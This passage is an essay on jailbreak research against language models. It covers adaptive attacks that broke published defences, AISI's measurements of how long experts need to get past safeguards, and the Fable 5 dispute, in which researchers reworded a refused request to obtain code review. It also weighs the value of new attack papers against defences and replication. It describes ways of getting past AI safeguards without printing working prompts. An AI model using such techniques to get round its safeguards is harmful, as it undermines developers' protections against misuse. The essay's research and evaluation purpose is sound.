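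The team tailored GCG, AutoDAN and DrAttack to the model but did not redesign them to get past each guardrail. Their low success rates show how well the guardrails handle familiar attacks, but a determined attacker would try to change the attack.

### The precedent in image recognition

Researchers in image recognition had already learned to distrust such results. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recounts that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke most of the defences they retested in 2018, and Tramèr and colleagues broke more in another round of adaptive tests in 2020.

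Researchers learned from these retests to use adaptive attacks, but according to Nasr and colleagues, most designers of language model defences no longer use them. Some reuse a fixed collection of prompts that worked on earlier models. Others run a general attack such as GCG without adapting it to the defence, often with too little computing power. Well-known attacks suit both shortcuts because their prompts and code are already available.

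Researchers take these shortcuts partly because thorough testing requires a lot of computation and skilled work. GCG's standard settings use 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries to build one string of about 20 tokens. Adapting the attack to a defence takes further work. In image recognition, programs that need little computation find attacks better than people do, but skilled people still regularly outperform programs at attacking language models. A convincing test of a jailbreak defence may therefore require hiring experts, which many academic teams can't afford.

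In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and broke all of them with attacks adapted to each one. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. This is strong evidence against taking a defence's published score at face value, but it doesn't show that the defences were useless. The team chose to test whether a well-resourced attacker could break each defence, and left open how much work that would take. A defence that takes a day to break may still deter people who would give up after ten minutes.

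### Defences built by companies

Companies can set up more realistic tests than most academics because they control the whole system and can pay people to attack it. They also learn about unpublished attacks. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), a talk about testing at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Xander Davies described working with OpenAI and Anthropic to find attacks on their systems, report them and help fix them. The attacks that researchers cite most may have little influence on defences built this way.

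Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers monitor conversations with a model. According to Anthropic's explanation, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), developers write rules describing which content is acceptable and which is not, then use the rules to generate training examples for the classifiers. One classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop the model partway through. Because this classifier checks for harmful content, it should in principle respond the same way whether a harmful answer was obtained with a GCG string or a story.

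Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the more recent safeguards for Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026. Anthropic combined classifiers with safety training and later analysis of misuse patterns, and doubled the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before release. It also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, creating what it calls a safety margin. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers should reach only harmless or borderline material.

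Some companies also offer bounties to outsiders who find ways around their safeguards, and Anthropic opened a programme for reports about Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Such programmes reward people for finding weaknesses that the company can fix, whether or not a research conference would accept the findings.

Companies use published attacks to test their safeguards. Nasr and colleagues cite work by Meta's Llama team and xAI as examples of testing with fixed collections of old prompts. Companies also appear to patch their models against famous attacks, as OpenAI probably did with GCG.

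### How long does it take to break a safeguard?

An ASR of zero may mean only that the tester gave up too soon, so AISI measures how long its experts need to find a working attack. It looks for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests to the same model. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, that it had found one in every system it had tested. The time needed varied widely, as this table of AISI's and Davies's results shows.

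| Comparison | Faster to break | Slower to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent models from two companies, biological misuse | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The first comparison is the most informative about known attacks. The expert broke the earlier system in ten minutes with an already public attack, but had to develop a new one for the later system. A public attack saves attackers most of the work until companies defend against it, so blocking such attacks is useful even if it does not make a system secure against experts.

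The second comparison shows that the improvements were selective. Biological misuse was one of the most heavily defended areas, and some safeguards covered only that kind of request. This suggests that companies chose which requests to defend against partly by how much harm they could do. Someone who tested the same model with requests for insults or help with ordinary crimes could correctly report an easy jailbreak, even though the model's strongest protection was working as intended.

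More capable models were not much harder to break in a public competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan. Scores on a test of scientific knowledge accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mainly to the effort and money that companies invest in them. If that is right, the kinds of misuse a company chooses to focus on have a large effect on how well its models resist each kind.

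Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". A tester may get lucky, and a beginner would need much longer than AISI's experts, who had practised for two years. The comparison between 10 minutes and 7 hours covers only two systems, and AISI cautions that a model's willingness to answer does not show whether the answer is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

The measurements may also become outdated quickly. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Newer measurements may be harder to obtain. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the two companies would not let AISI test their new models.

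### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a dispute over one jailbreak report showed how outside attention can affect a company's defences. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, together with Mythos 5, a version for selected cyber defence partners that had fewer safeguards. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

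The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon. Anthropic privately showed the report to Katie Moussouris, the head of the security company Luta Security, who read it. She explains in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers gave the models code containing known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

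The government gave little public explanation. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order cited national security authorities without specifying the concern. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed Anthropic's response to problems with the release. Willison quotes an Axios report in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the solution might be for Anthropic to change its attitude. These accounts suggest that Anthropic's relationship with the government mattered as well as the jailbreak. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, questioned whether the order was based on objective security concerns at all.

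Anthropic maintained that the technique was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, several less capable models could identify the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw, but every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion. Moussouris, who told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her, also thought other models would find the same flaws.

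Moussouris went further and denied that the technique was a jailbreak. Fortune (2026) quotes her calling it "Defense Oriented Prompting", meaning that it used abilities that people protecting software need. Calling it a jailbreak is defensible under the broad definition, since rewording a request got the researchers help that Fable 5 had first refused. But that definition assumes the model should have refused. Finding flaws is the first step in both repairing and attacking software, so one expert could see the same answer as a safeguard failure and another as normal service.

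The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on July 1. By then, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* describes the government and Anthropic as cooperating to address the concerns.

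The 99% figure, like the perplexity filter's success against GCG, measures performance only on the technique the defence was designed to stop. Anthropic also acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. Flagged requests went to an older model, Opus 4.8. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argued that this was the harm she had predicted. She also thought other US companies were now under pressure to adopt overly sensitive guardrails to avoid similar controls.

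### Publicity and severity

Amazon's report was private, but it did not need citations to have influence because it reached officials who could force Anthropic to withdraw a product. Publicity came afterwards, when customers lost access and dozens of security experts signed an open letter calling for the controls to end. Publicity alone therefore does not explain the new defence.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that AISI's Davies had already announced "substantial progress" on June 9 towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, a potentially more serious attack. His team had needed a few hours to get harmful answers to single questions, and two more days to make the model sometimes carry out several harmful steps with tools. It was not clear whether this contributed to the government's decision. Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak by the end of June.

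The case shows that a company may act urgently on a finding it considers minor. Anthropic trained the new classifier within 18 days of the order, although it believed the technique exposed only routine defensive work. It had a strong reason to prioritise the fix however severe the problem was, because in practice, if not formally, it needed the fix to get its product back. This doesn't prove that Anthropic fixed the wrong problem, since officials may have had good reasons for concern that they did not make public.

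Anthropic responded by proposing a common way to judge the severity of jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can use it to cause harm, and how easily others can obtain it. SecurityBrief UK reports that Anthropic later presented this as a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale from CJS-0 to CJS-4.

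Under the fourth criterion, companies have good reason to consider publicity, because an attack that anyone can copy from the internet is more urgent than the same attack known only to one research team. But publicity alone doesn't determine the score, because the first criterion also counts. If Anthropic's tests were right, the technique in Amazon's report would have scored low on the first criterion, because attackers could already get the same help from weaker models.

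## Is another jailbreak paper worth writing?

Anthropic's proposed scale rates a jailbreak's severity partly by how much it adds to what attackers can already do. A researcher planning a new attack could similarly ask how much it would add to what the field already knows. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), a post for the ICLR conference's blog track, Javier Rando argues that most new attacks add very little.

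Rando treats jailbreaks as a way to evaluate safeguards and thinks the early ones taught researchers a lot. They showed that rewording a request could defeat a model's training to refuse, and methods such as GCG then showed that a program could find jailbreaks at scale. But Rando compares later work to the ImageNet competition, in which teams tried to label the same kinds of photographs slightly more accurately each year. In a typical paper Rando objects to, researchers slightly change an attack that already works on some models and report a 5% higher attack success rate on those models.

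### What would make a paper worthwhile?

Rando thinks a jailbreak paper at a main conference should uncover a weakness in a model or defence that its makers claim is robust. The test requests should also violate the policy the model was trained to follow, since a model that answers a permitted request hasn't failed.

Rando advises against starting on a new jailbreak without a strong reason. Another fictional scenario or cipher would not justify another paper, because researchers already know that both work on models. Neither would a small change that gets an old attack past a patch, since nobody expects a patch to fix the underlying weakness. Rando gives attacks that alter a model's internal state as an example of something new, and encourages work on new kinds of system, such as AI agents and models that take images as well as text.

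The claim that small gains in ASR mean little has good support, because differences in judges and numbers of attempts can easily produce them. The choice of settings matters too. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, a 2026 paper, tested many variants of two attack families on three models. The best single variant's ASR was 18 to 33 percentage points below the combined coverage of all the variants.

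Rando gives no count to support the claim that most jailbreak papers look the same, but *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for it. It proposes that new jailbreaks mostly recombine techniques from earlier ones. According to PaperNotes' summary, the researchers extracted about 17,000 "adversarial skills" from 32 attack papers and reduced them to about 400 building blocks. A few of these blocks were enough to describe an attack they had not used before.

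An attack made of existing building blocks can still be useful, though. Four hundred building blocks can form 79,800 pairs and more than ten million groups of three, and a model that resists each one separately may fail against a combination. All of GCG's main elements had close predecessors, yet it succeeded far more often than the earlier AutoPrompt. A strict reading of Rando's tests might have discouraged GCG's inventors, although Rando considers it one of the important early attacks.

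Rando also observes that researchers still evaluate defences with the original GCG instead of its slightly improved successors. At least one later attack, LAA, clearly beat GCG when one team tested both, so the continued use of GCG doesn't show that later attacks were useless. Researchers may keep using GCG because it is familiar and allows comparison with older results, even when a stronger attack would test a defence better.

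### The comparison with buffer overflows

Rando's model for a healthier field is research on buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw in which a program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for an input but doesn't check the input's length. An input that is too long can overwrite the address where the program will continue, according to CS 161's course textbook, *Memory Safety Vulnerabilities*. An attacker can then make the program run different code. The Morris worm of 1988 sent 536 bytes to a program that had room for 512, according to course slides from the University of Virginia (2017).

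A well-known article, "Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit", explained how to exploit buffer overflows. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, Rando argues that academics did not follow it with hundreds of papers that each exploited another overflow. The important later work either exploited overflows in a fundamentally new way, for example by reusing code already in memory, or defended against them. One defence places a known value beside the return address and stops the program if that value changes.

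The Virginia slides fit this history, since they divide overflow attacks into three generations by what the attacker overwrites or exploits. But Rando doesn't count the overflow papers, so the contrast with jailbreaks remains an impression.

The comparison is also imperfect because language models have no equivalent to the end of a buffer. Writing past that end is always an error, so software can check for signs of it without knowing what the attacker wants. Stanford University's *64-bit Linux Return-Oriented Programming* describes three countermeasures that came with a standard installation of Ubuntu in 2012. But the same answer from a language model may be harmless to one person and dangerous to another, so jailbreak researchers may need to keep studying individual attacks for longer than overflow researchers did.

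### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

The position paper that Rando and colleagues published in February 2025 centers on the lack of a clear boundary. They compare defending language models with the older problem of stopping attackers from making an image classifier mislabel a picture. In a common version, an attacker may change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. Everyone can agree on what the attacker may do and whether the attack worked, yet after a decade researchers have largely failed to solve even this "toy" problem.

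Jailbreaks are harder to define than attacks on image classifiers because attackers can type anything. Getting a model to repeat a harmful sentence might count as a success under a literal definition, but it would reveal no meaningful weakness. Jailbreaks are also harder to solve, because a program can't adjust words by tiny amounts as it can pixels, and because nobody can prove that a defence works against an unlimited set of inputs. They are harder to evaluate because the judge is often another language model. A defence that used the same judge to block answers would get a perfect score, even if the judge missed many harmful ones.

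Rando and colleagues list seven such difficulties, and all but one, separating training data from test data, apply to jailbreaks. They warn that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress. The individual difficulties are well documented, and *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) also describes problems at each of three stages of evaluation. But the warning is a forecast based largely on what happened with images.

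They also discuss a more hopeful interpretation, that the problems look harder because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. They respond by separating two reasons for doing the research. A paper about real-world security can be valuable without a precise definition of harm if the danger is clear and immediate. A paper meant to advance scientific understanding should tackle a narrow problem that researchers can define and measure. They want authors to state which kind of paper they are writing, and reviewers to judge it accordingly.

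Rando and colleagues say there is no clear standard for which attacks count as "novel". This partly undermines the advice in Rando's later post that researchers should decide whether their attack exploits a new weakness, since two experts could apply that test honestly and disagree.

### Does incremental work train researchers?

Rando circulated the post before publication and responded to colleagues' objections in the final version on ICLR Blogposts. Some argued that even incremental jailbreak papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that may eventually lead to a breakthrough. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) points out that even bloggers can develop and maintain working jailbreaks, whereas defences take substantial effort. A student can therefore start with attacks and learn to run models, design a test and analyse failures without a large budget.

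Rando largely agrees but would prefer newcomers to learn on problems where their work is more likely to make a difference, and points them to a research agenda with hundreds of open questions. Nobody seems to have measured whether people who start with jailbreaks later do more important safety research, or whether they would have learned as much from another project. The training argument is also a stronger reason to do the work than to publish it, since a student could learn most of the same skills by reproducing an old attack.

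AI has since weakened the case for publishing incremental attacks. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that received a library of existing attacks and a script for scoring new ones, then improved the attacks without human help. Their methods outperformed more than 30 existing ones. Against an open safeguard model from OpenAI, the best had an ASR of 80% on new requests about weapons, compared with at most 50% for the existing methods. These attacks need access to a model's parameters, so the result doesn't show that agents can replace people who find weaknesses through conversation. But a modest improvement on GCG contributes less if an agent can produce it on demand.

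### Can authors judge their own work in advance?

Another objection is that researchers can't easily tell which projects will matter and may be biased towards thinking their own paper is the exception. Rando accepts this, but thinks the post can still encourage self-reflection and that authors should discuss their ideas with outsiders before starting.

Some evidence suggests that authors judge their work better than this objection implies. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) reports a large experiment at a leading AI conference in which authors ranked their own submissions. The rankings predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did. However, authors were comparing finished papers, and an author who can pick the best of five jailbreak papers may still be wrong to think any of them was worth writing. Citations are also a poor measure of whether a paper improved safety.

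A researcher could use the result by comparing several project ideas instead of asking whether one is good enough. Reviewers can also help. USENIX, which runs one of the main security conferences, requires authors to describe the attacker they assume and how general and practical the attack is. Its 2026 ethics guidelines add that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to do the research or not to publish it.

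### Mapping threats before defending against them

Zhang, who counted more attack papers than defence papers, discusses another reason to continue attack research, which is that developers can't defend a system well until they know how it fails. A defence built too early may be weak or give people false confidence. Attack research can also show that a threat is smaller than people feared. Zhang gives the example of gradient inversion, which tries to reconstruct private training data from the updates a model sends during training. A later survey found some of these attacks weaker than earlier papers had suggested.

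Zhang replies that researchers have studied attacks in several areas for years, including altered images and model theft, and that another attack paper in those areas may be worth less than a better defence. Zhang also argues that the gap between attack and defence papers should have narrowed as the field matured, but it grew. The growing gap is weaker evidence, because researchers may keep getting new systems to study as the field matures, and Zhang's data cover recent work on language models poorly.

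The mapping argument for jailbreak research is stronger for some threats than for others. Iyer and colleagues' taxonomy contains 377 types of attack for getting harmful text but only 27 for disrupting a service. Another way to get harmful text would probably teach developers less than another way to disrupt a service, although these counts don't show how serious either threat is. Zhang reaches a similar compromise, arguing that some areas still need more attacks and others need better defences.

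Attackers may also keep their best methods secret. The blog post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* compares this to saving unknown software flaws for valuable targets. If that is right, companies can't rely on observed misuse to find every serious weakness, and researchers have to look for some themselves. The claim is hard to test because methods kept secret leave little evidence.

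### Do defences need fresh attacks?

Designers who test a defence only against old attacks often overestimate it, as Nasr and colleagues showed when they broke 12 published defences. Benchmarks make the problem worse by going out of date. In their conference slides, Fang and colleagues point out that a benchmark with a fixed set of attacks misses those published after its release until someone turns them into working code.

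But an evaluator can make a fresh test by adapting an old attack to the defence, without inventing and naming a new one, and Rando already welcomes papers that break a supposedly robust defence. *Claudini* proposes that defence designers use automated attack research as a minimum test, which would give them fresh attacks without waiting for another paper. Publishing an attack in full can make it less useful for testing. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* recommends telling developers about the general weakness but keeping the exact prompts private, partly so that developers don't tune their systems to the test. Trusted reviewers could still check the results, and dated submissions could preserve the researchers' credit.

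Attacks also supply examples for training defences. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, measure how much each attack helps:

Value added = defence score with the attack − defence score without it

Suppose a defence scores 0.20 with no examples and 0.60 with examples of attack A. Attack B, a close copy of A, would also raise the score to 0.60 on its own, but adding it after A raises the score only to 0.62. Zhou and colleagues average the value each attack adds over every order in which a defender could add them, which gives A and B 0.21 each. This divides credit fairly, but for someone deciding whether to develop B when A already exists, the relevant number is the 0.02 that B adds after A.

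In one experiment, researchers tested ten types of attack by putting examples of one type at a time into a Llama 3 model's instructions to help it resist jailbreaks. An attack's success rate against the undefended model was only weakly correlated with how much its examples helped (the rank correlation was 0.215). Role-play never succeeded against the undefended model, but its examples were the second most helpful. Optimised strings, the family that includes GCG, succeeded 62% of the time, but their examples ranked seventh.

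The result is only suggestive, because with ten types of attack the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7. The difference in rank also exaggerates the difference in benefit, since the defence scored 0.890 with role-play and 0.846 with optimised strings.

ASR did better in a second experiment, on a Ministral model, where the score also accounted for how often the model refused harmless requests.

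| Attacks used as examples | Score with two attacks | Score with four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Highest ASR | 0.572 | 0.861 |
| Random choice (average of five) | 0.618 | 0.534 |
| Chosen by Zhou and colleagues' method | 0.854 | 0.940 |

Choosing attacks by their success rate did slightly worse than choosing at random with two attacks, but much better with four. Random sets of four did worse on average than random sets of two, so adding attacks doesn't automatically make a better defence. These experiments tested attacks as training examples, though, and an attack that is useless for training may still expose a model's weakness in testing.

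### Are existing defences going unused?

Zhang also considers the view that the field has enough defence papers but does too little to put their ideas to use. Defences can be costly to deploy, and companies may already have good ones that they don't publish. If so, engineers who make existing defences practical and maintain them could improve security more than new papers would.

The history of buffer overflows supports this view, because countermeasures protected ordinary users once operating systems included them. There is also evidence that models remain vulnerable to familiar attacks. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that the most effective attack against the newest model it tested was PAP, a persuasion method that makes no repeated attempts. More than half of the successes of TAP, which refines its prompts over several steps, came at the first step.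 Developers hardly need a new attack to learn that persuasion works, but these results don't show whether they failed to use a suitable defence or lacked one that worked well enough.

Zhang answers that private engineering doesn't give researchers a shared understanding of what works. Better deployment and more public defence research could therefore both be necessary. Zhang would broaden the call for defence papers to include maintaining benchmarks, fixing problems that testers find, and helping companies share what they learn. Whether deployment or public research is the main bottleneck remains a matter of judgement, because nobody has measured how many deployed systems use published defences or why others don't.

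Some of Rando's more optimistic colleagues think systems are already becoming safer. Rando agrees that systems are harder to break in practice, but attributes most of the progress to closed systems with many components. AISI's tests fit both views. Its experts needed hours instead of minutes to break some newer systems, but by the end of 2025 they had broken every system they tested. Closed systems can protect users while making it harder for outsiders to learn why the protection works.

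### Where the two sides agree

Rando and Zhang both value attacks that reveal a new kind of weakness, and people who defend incremental work have no reason to object to such attacks. Rando wants researchers to stop writing most papers about familiar attacks, but Zhang doesn't want fewer attack papers overall. Rando also wants to keep the bar for defence papers high, while Zhang thinks defences already face a stricter standard than attacks and that few can meet it.

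Reviewers could largely meet both demands by being strict about testing but more flexible about results. They could require an adaptive attack on every proposed defence. They could then accept a defence that fails against some attacks if it makes others much harder to carry out and the authors clearly report both results.

Familiar attacks that break new defences are harder to judge. Suppose a new role-play scenario gets past a safeguard that had withstood months of expert testing. The attack meets Rando's requirement to break something its makers called robust, but it also exploits a known weakness. A paper that explained why the safeguard failed could help people build the next one. If the authors could report only that the scenario worked, telling the developer privately would probably do as much good.

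## What could shift effort towards replication and defence?

Academics need accepted papers to get jobs and grants, so many proposals to encourage replication and defence would change what conferences accept. Others would make published work easier to check, or pay people to check it.

### A place to publish refutations

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR should each create a track for "Refutations and Critiques". Researchers could submit evidence that an earlier paper was wrong or misleading, and the conference would attach an accepted critique to the original paper. Someone who spent six months checking a result would then get a prestigious publication for that work.

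Leading machine-learning conferences have no editorial board that can withdraw a flawed paper, and they can't force its authors to correct it. One researcher found that the inventors of a new training method had compared it with a badly tuned rival. The researcher posted this on Twitter but never wrote a paper, saying that the research community would not value one. Inventors of jailbreak attacks can also benefit from weak baselines.

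Important critiques sometimes get into the main tracks, and one that questioned years of apparent progress in reinforcement learning won an award. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that reviewers are often indifferent to the paper being criticized and occasionally have ties to its authors. They acknowledge relying partly on anecdotes, because there is little peer-reviewed evidence on what happens to critiques.

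Publishing replications in a prestigious journal may not be enough, since hardly anyone cited those in the *American Economic Review*. Attaching critiques to the original papers might do more, since anyone who looked up a paper would see that someone had challenged it.

The proposed track could also concentrate attention further on a few attacks. Reviewers would judge a critique partly by the influence of the paper it criticises, so a refutation of an attack that only two papers mention would score poorly compared with a refutation of a popular belief about GCG. Favouring influential papers is a sensible use of reviewers' time, but it would leave most published attacks unchecked.

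Refutations can be wrong too. Critics of Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defence against altered inputs, first reported that it was not robust, then found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. Such a mistake could particularly damage a defence, because reviewers already expect defences to fail. Schaeffer and colleagues would therefore give the original authors a role in reviewing a refutation of their work.

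Some claims are too vague to refute. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini made this complaint in 2020 about InstaHide, whose inventors called it private without defining privacy. The claim that a jailbreak defence blocks "harmful" answers has the same problem unless its designers specify which answers count as harmful.

### The new track at NeurIPS

NeurIPS opened a narrower track in 2026 with the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC), which began at ICLR in 2018 by inviting researchers to rerun published work. The challenge's organisers explain in NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* that such studies are hard to reward when papers are usually judged on novelty. They have tried to compensate by adding more recognition over the years, including publication in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) and, in 2025, a conference of their own.

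NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* requires a study to meet TMLR's standard first. NeurIPS welcomes successful replications as well as failed ones, which removes the pressure to find something wrong. But the call is for studies of work published since 2025 in top machine-learning conferences and journals. As written, this rules out a re-test of the 2023 GCG preprint. It may also rule out re-tests of papers from security conferences, where attacks outnumber defences by the widest margin.

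The track accepted 16 papers, according to the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026). None of the titles mentions jailbreaks, though one study re-tests a defence against malicious AI editing of people's photographs. Four of the papers examine the same two original papers. Independent repeats are useful, but this much overlap among 16 papers suggests that nobody is coordinating which results to check.

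One of the award winners, by Schaeffer and two colleagues, critiques min-p, a method for choosing a language model's next word. It appears to be the example that accompanied their 2025 proposal, so at least one paper of the kind they had in mind has now won an award.

Sixteen reproducibility studies are few for a conference whose main track accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, according to a forum post by the user root in *NeurIPS 2025 Decision Storm*, but they make up a fifth of the TMLR papers there. The 64 other TMLR papers that NeurIPS (2026) selected for its journal track are a fairer comparison because they went through the same journal.

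It is too early to say whether the track has changed what researchers work on. Studies that TMLR accepted as early as June 2025 were eligible, so some authors had probably finished their work before they knew about the track. A better test will be whether submissions increase in later years, and whether people who have built careers on new methods start to contribute.

### Negative results and submission limits

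NeurIPS (2026) also let authors label a main-track paper as a negative result. The label changes how reviewers interpret their criteria, but the conference warns that the bar for significance and originality is high. Its two examples are a proof that several definitions of fairness can't all hold at once, and a famous demonstration that standard theory couldn't explain why neural networks work on new data. A student's finding that a new attack failed to beat GCG would have little chance of meeting that standard.

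Another label, "Concept & Feasibility", could help defences more. It covers highly original ideas that are too broad to validate in one paper. Many defences fit that description, but a modest improvement to a guardrail would not. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* also encourages detailed analysis of existing methods and their limitations. That could include replications that offer new insights.

Conferences can also limit how many papers each person submits, which might discourage minor variations on known attacks. ICLR set a maximum of 20 per author for its 2027 conference. This will affect very few people, because fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than that the year before. STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, set its 2027 limit at five.

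ICLR's second limit, which will affect more people, lets each person submit only one paper that has no author qualified to review for the conference. About 20% of submissions in 2026 had no author among the reviewers. ICLR rejected a quarter of those without full review, and accepted the rest at about half the rate of other papers. The organisers say that many in this group were clearly low-quality or AI-generated, but that others were excellent.

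A submission limit makes authors choose among their papers, and they will probably choose the one that reviewers are most likely to accept. Suppose two students have finished a new jailbreak and a replication of an old one, but can submit only one. ICLR describes a significant finding as "new, unexpected, and important", so they have good reason to pick the jailbreak. Submission limits could therefore reduce the number of replications unless reviewers also start to value them more. ICLR acknowledges a different side effect, which is that qualified reviewers might lend their names to papers they didn't work on.

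### Shared names and shared software

A shared system of identifiers would make it harder to present an old attack as a new one. Software security already has one, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each publicly reported flaw a number. A similar record for a jailbreak could list its other names, the paper that introduced it, and every later attempt to reproduce it. Authors would have to explain how their attack differed from existing entries, and people who re-tested an attack would get visible credit.

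Iyer and colleagues, who found GCG under 29 names, have released much of the material needed to start. Their public files, which anyone may reuse, include all 6,366 mentions of attacks, with the source of each and whether the attack was new. But their taxonomy is too coarse to supply the identifiers, because 60 of its 507 types each contain at least ten distinct techniques, and one, for altered images, contains 126. The 2,521 attack groups would work better, though someone would have to keep merging duplicates and settling disputes.

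There is no evidence yet that identifiers would change what people study. They could make matters worse if researchers collected them as a sign of achievement. A registry could reduce that risk by marking each attack as provisional until an independent team had made it work.

Shared test software can reduce the work of comparing methods. Jailbreak Foundry, the system that Fang and colleagues used to rerun 30 attacks, supplies code that most attacks need, such as the code for sending requests and recording answers. On average, 82.5% of the code for each attack came from these shared parts. The software also has a standard format for defences, so someone with a new guardrail could test it against many attacks without rebuilding them. Reviewers could then reasonably expect such a test from every defence paper.

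However, reviewers might accept a good score on a shared ranking as a substitute for an adaptive attack. The ranking also requires everyone to use the same judge, so any bias in that judge would affect every result. Attacks that don't fit the software, such as those that slow a service down, could receive even less attention than they do now.

Authors could make their results easier to check by releasing better code. Chu and colleagues propose a checklist for benchmark authors, after finding flawless installation guides for only 16% of the benchmarks they studied. Only 6% came with any discussion of ethics, and some code repositories displayed successful jailbreak responses with no warning or restriction. Requiring all authors to publish their code could therefore give attackers useful material. Conferences could avoid this by letting reviewers inspect sensitive files in private.

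### Cheaper papers and cheaper checks

AI agents have made it easier both to write a paper and to check one. ICLR complains that they can produce "paper-shaped objects" for people who can't verify the claims inside, and thinks current systems have poor taste in research questions. In response, the NeurIPS (2026) track for position papers required text written substantially by people, and ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires a section disclosing how the authors used AI. These rules don't affect whether a replication counts as a contribution.

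The effect on checking could be larger. Fang and colleagues' agents took about 28 minutes per attack. At that speed, rebuilding all 1,133 attacks that Iyer and colleagues counted as new would take about 530 hours, or 22 days, if the agents worked on one at a time. The real figure would be higher, because Fang and colleagues chose attacks that suited their system, and each attack would still need to be run against a model. Even so, a single laboratory could now do this work, which once looked impossible.

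In the summer of 2026, the AI company Hugging Face ran a much larger experiment, inviting people to use coding agents to reproduce papers from that year's ICML conference. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge then assessed the results.

| Result | Papers | Share of those examined |
|---|---|---|
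| At least one claim verified | about 1,135 | 51% |
| Fully reproduced | 266 | 12% |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | about 510 | 23% |
| Independent teams disagreed | 242 | 11% |

The categories overlap. The 12% is also a poor estimate of the share of papers that are sound, because many replication attempts were inconclusive. Some teams lacked the necessary data or code, and others could afford only a small version of the original experiment.

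The project found real errors, including a flawed theorem about robustness, and some authors have started to correct their papers. But human reviewers found that a few of the supposed falsifications were wrong. Abid concludes that the agents still need human oversight to spot bad assumptions and interpret results. A check that takes little effort to run can therefore create a lot of work for the author who has to answer it.

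Agents can also compare a paper with its code without running the full experiment. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues applied this method to 100 randomly chosen papers. The agents reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers that had code available. Eleven researchers reviewed 120 of the reported discrepancies and judged 1.7% (about two) incorrect and another 8.3% correct or partly correct but trivial.

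That error rate is low enough for conferences to consider using such audits in ordinary review. However, many of the discrepancies were missing files or differences between the code and the description, which don't necessarily make a result wrong. The human check also couldn't show how many problems the agents had missed. Audits could help authors most before submission, when mistakes are easiest to fix.

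If AI agents reduce the work needed for attacks and replications by the same proportion, researchers who want recognition will still prefer attacks. Agents will shift effort towards replication only if they reduce the work needed for replications by a larger proportion, or if conferences reward replications more. Meanwhile, the number of expert reviewers grows slowly, so their time becomes the main constraint on both kinds of work.

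### Paying for checks and defences

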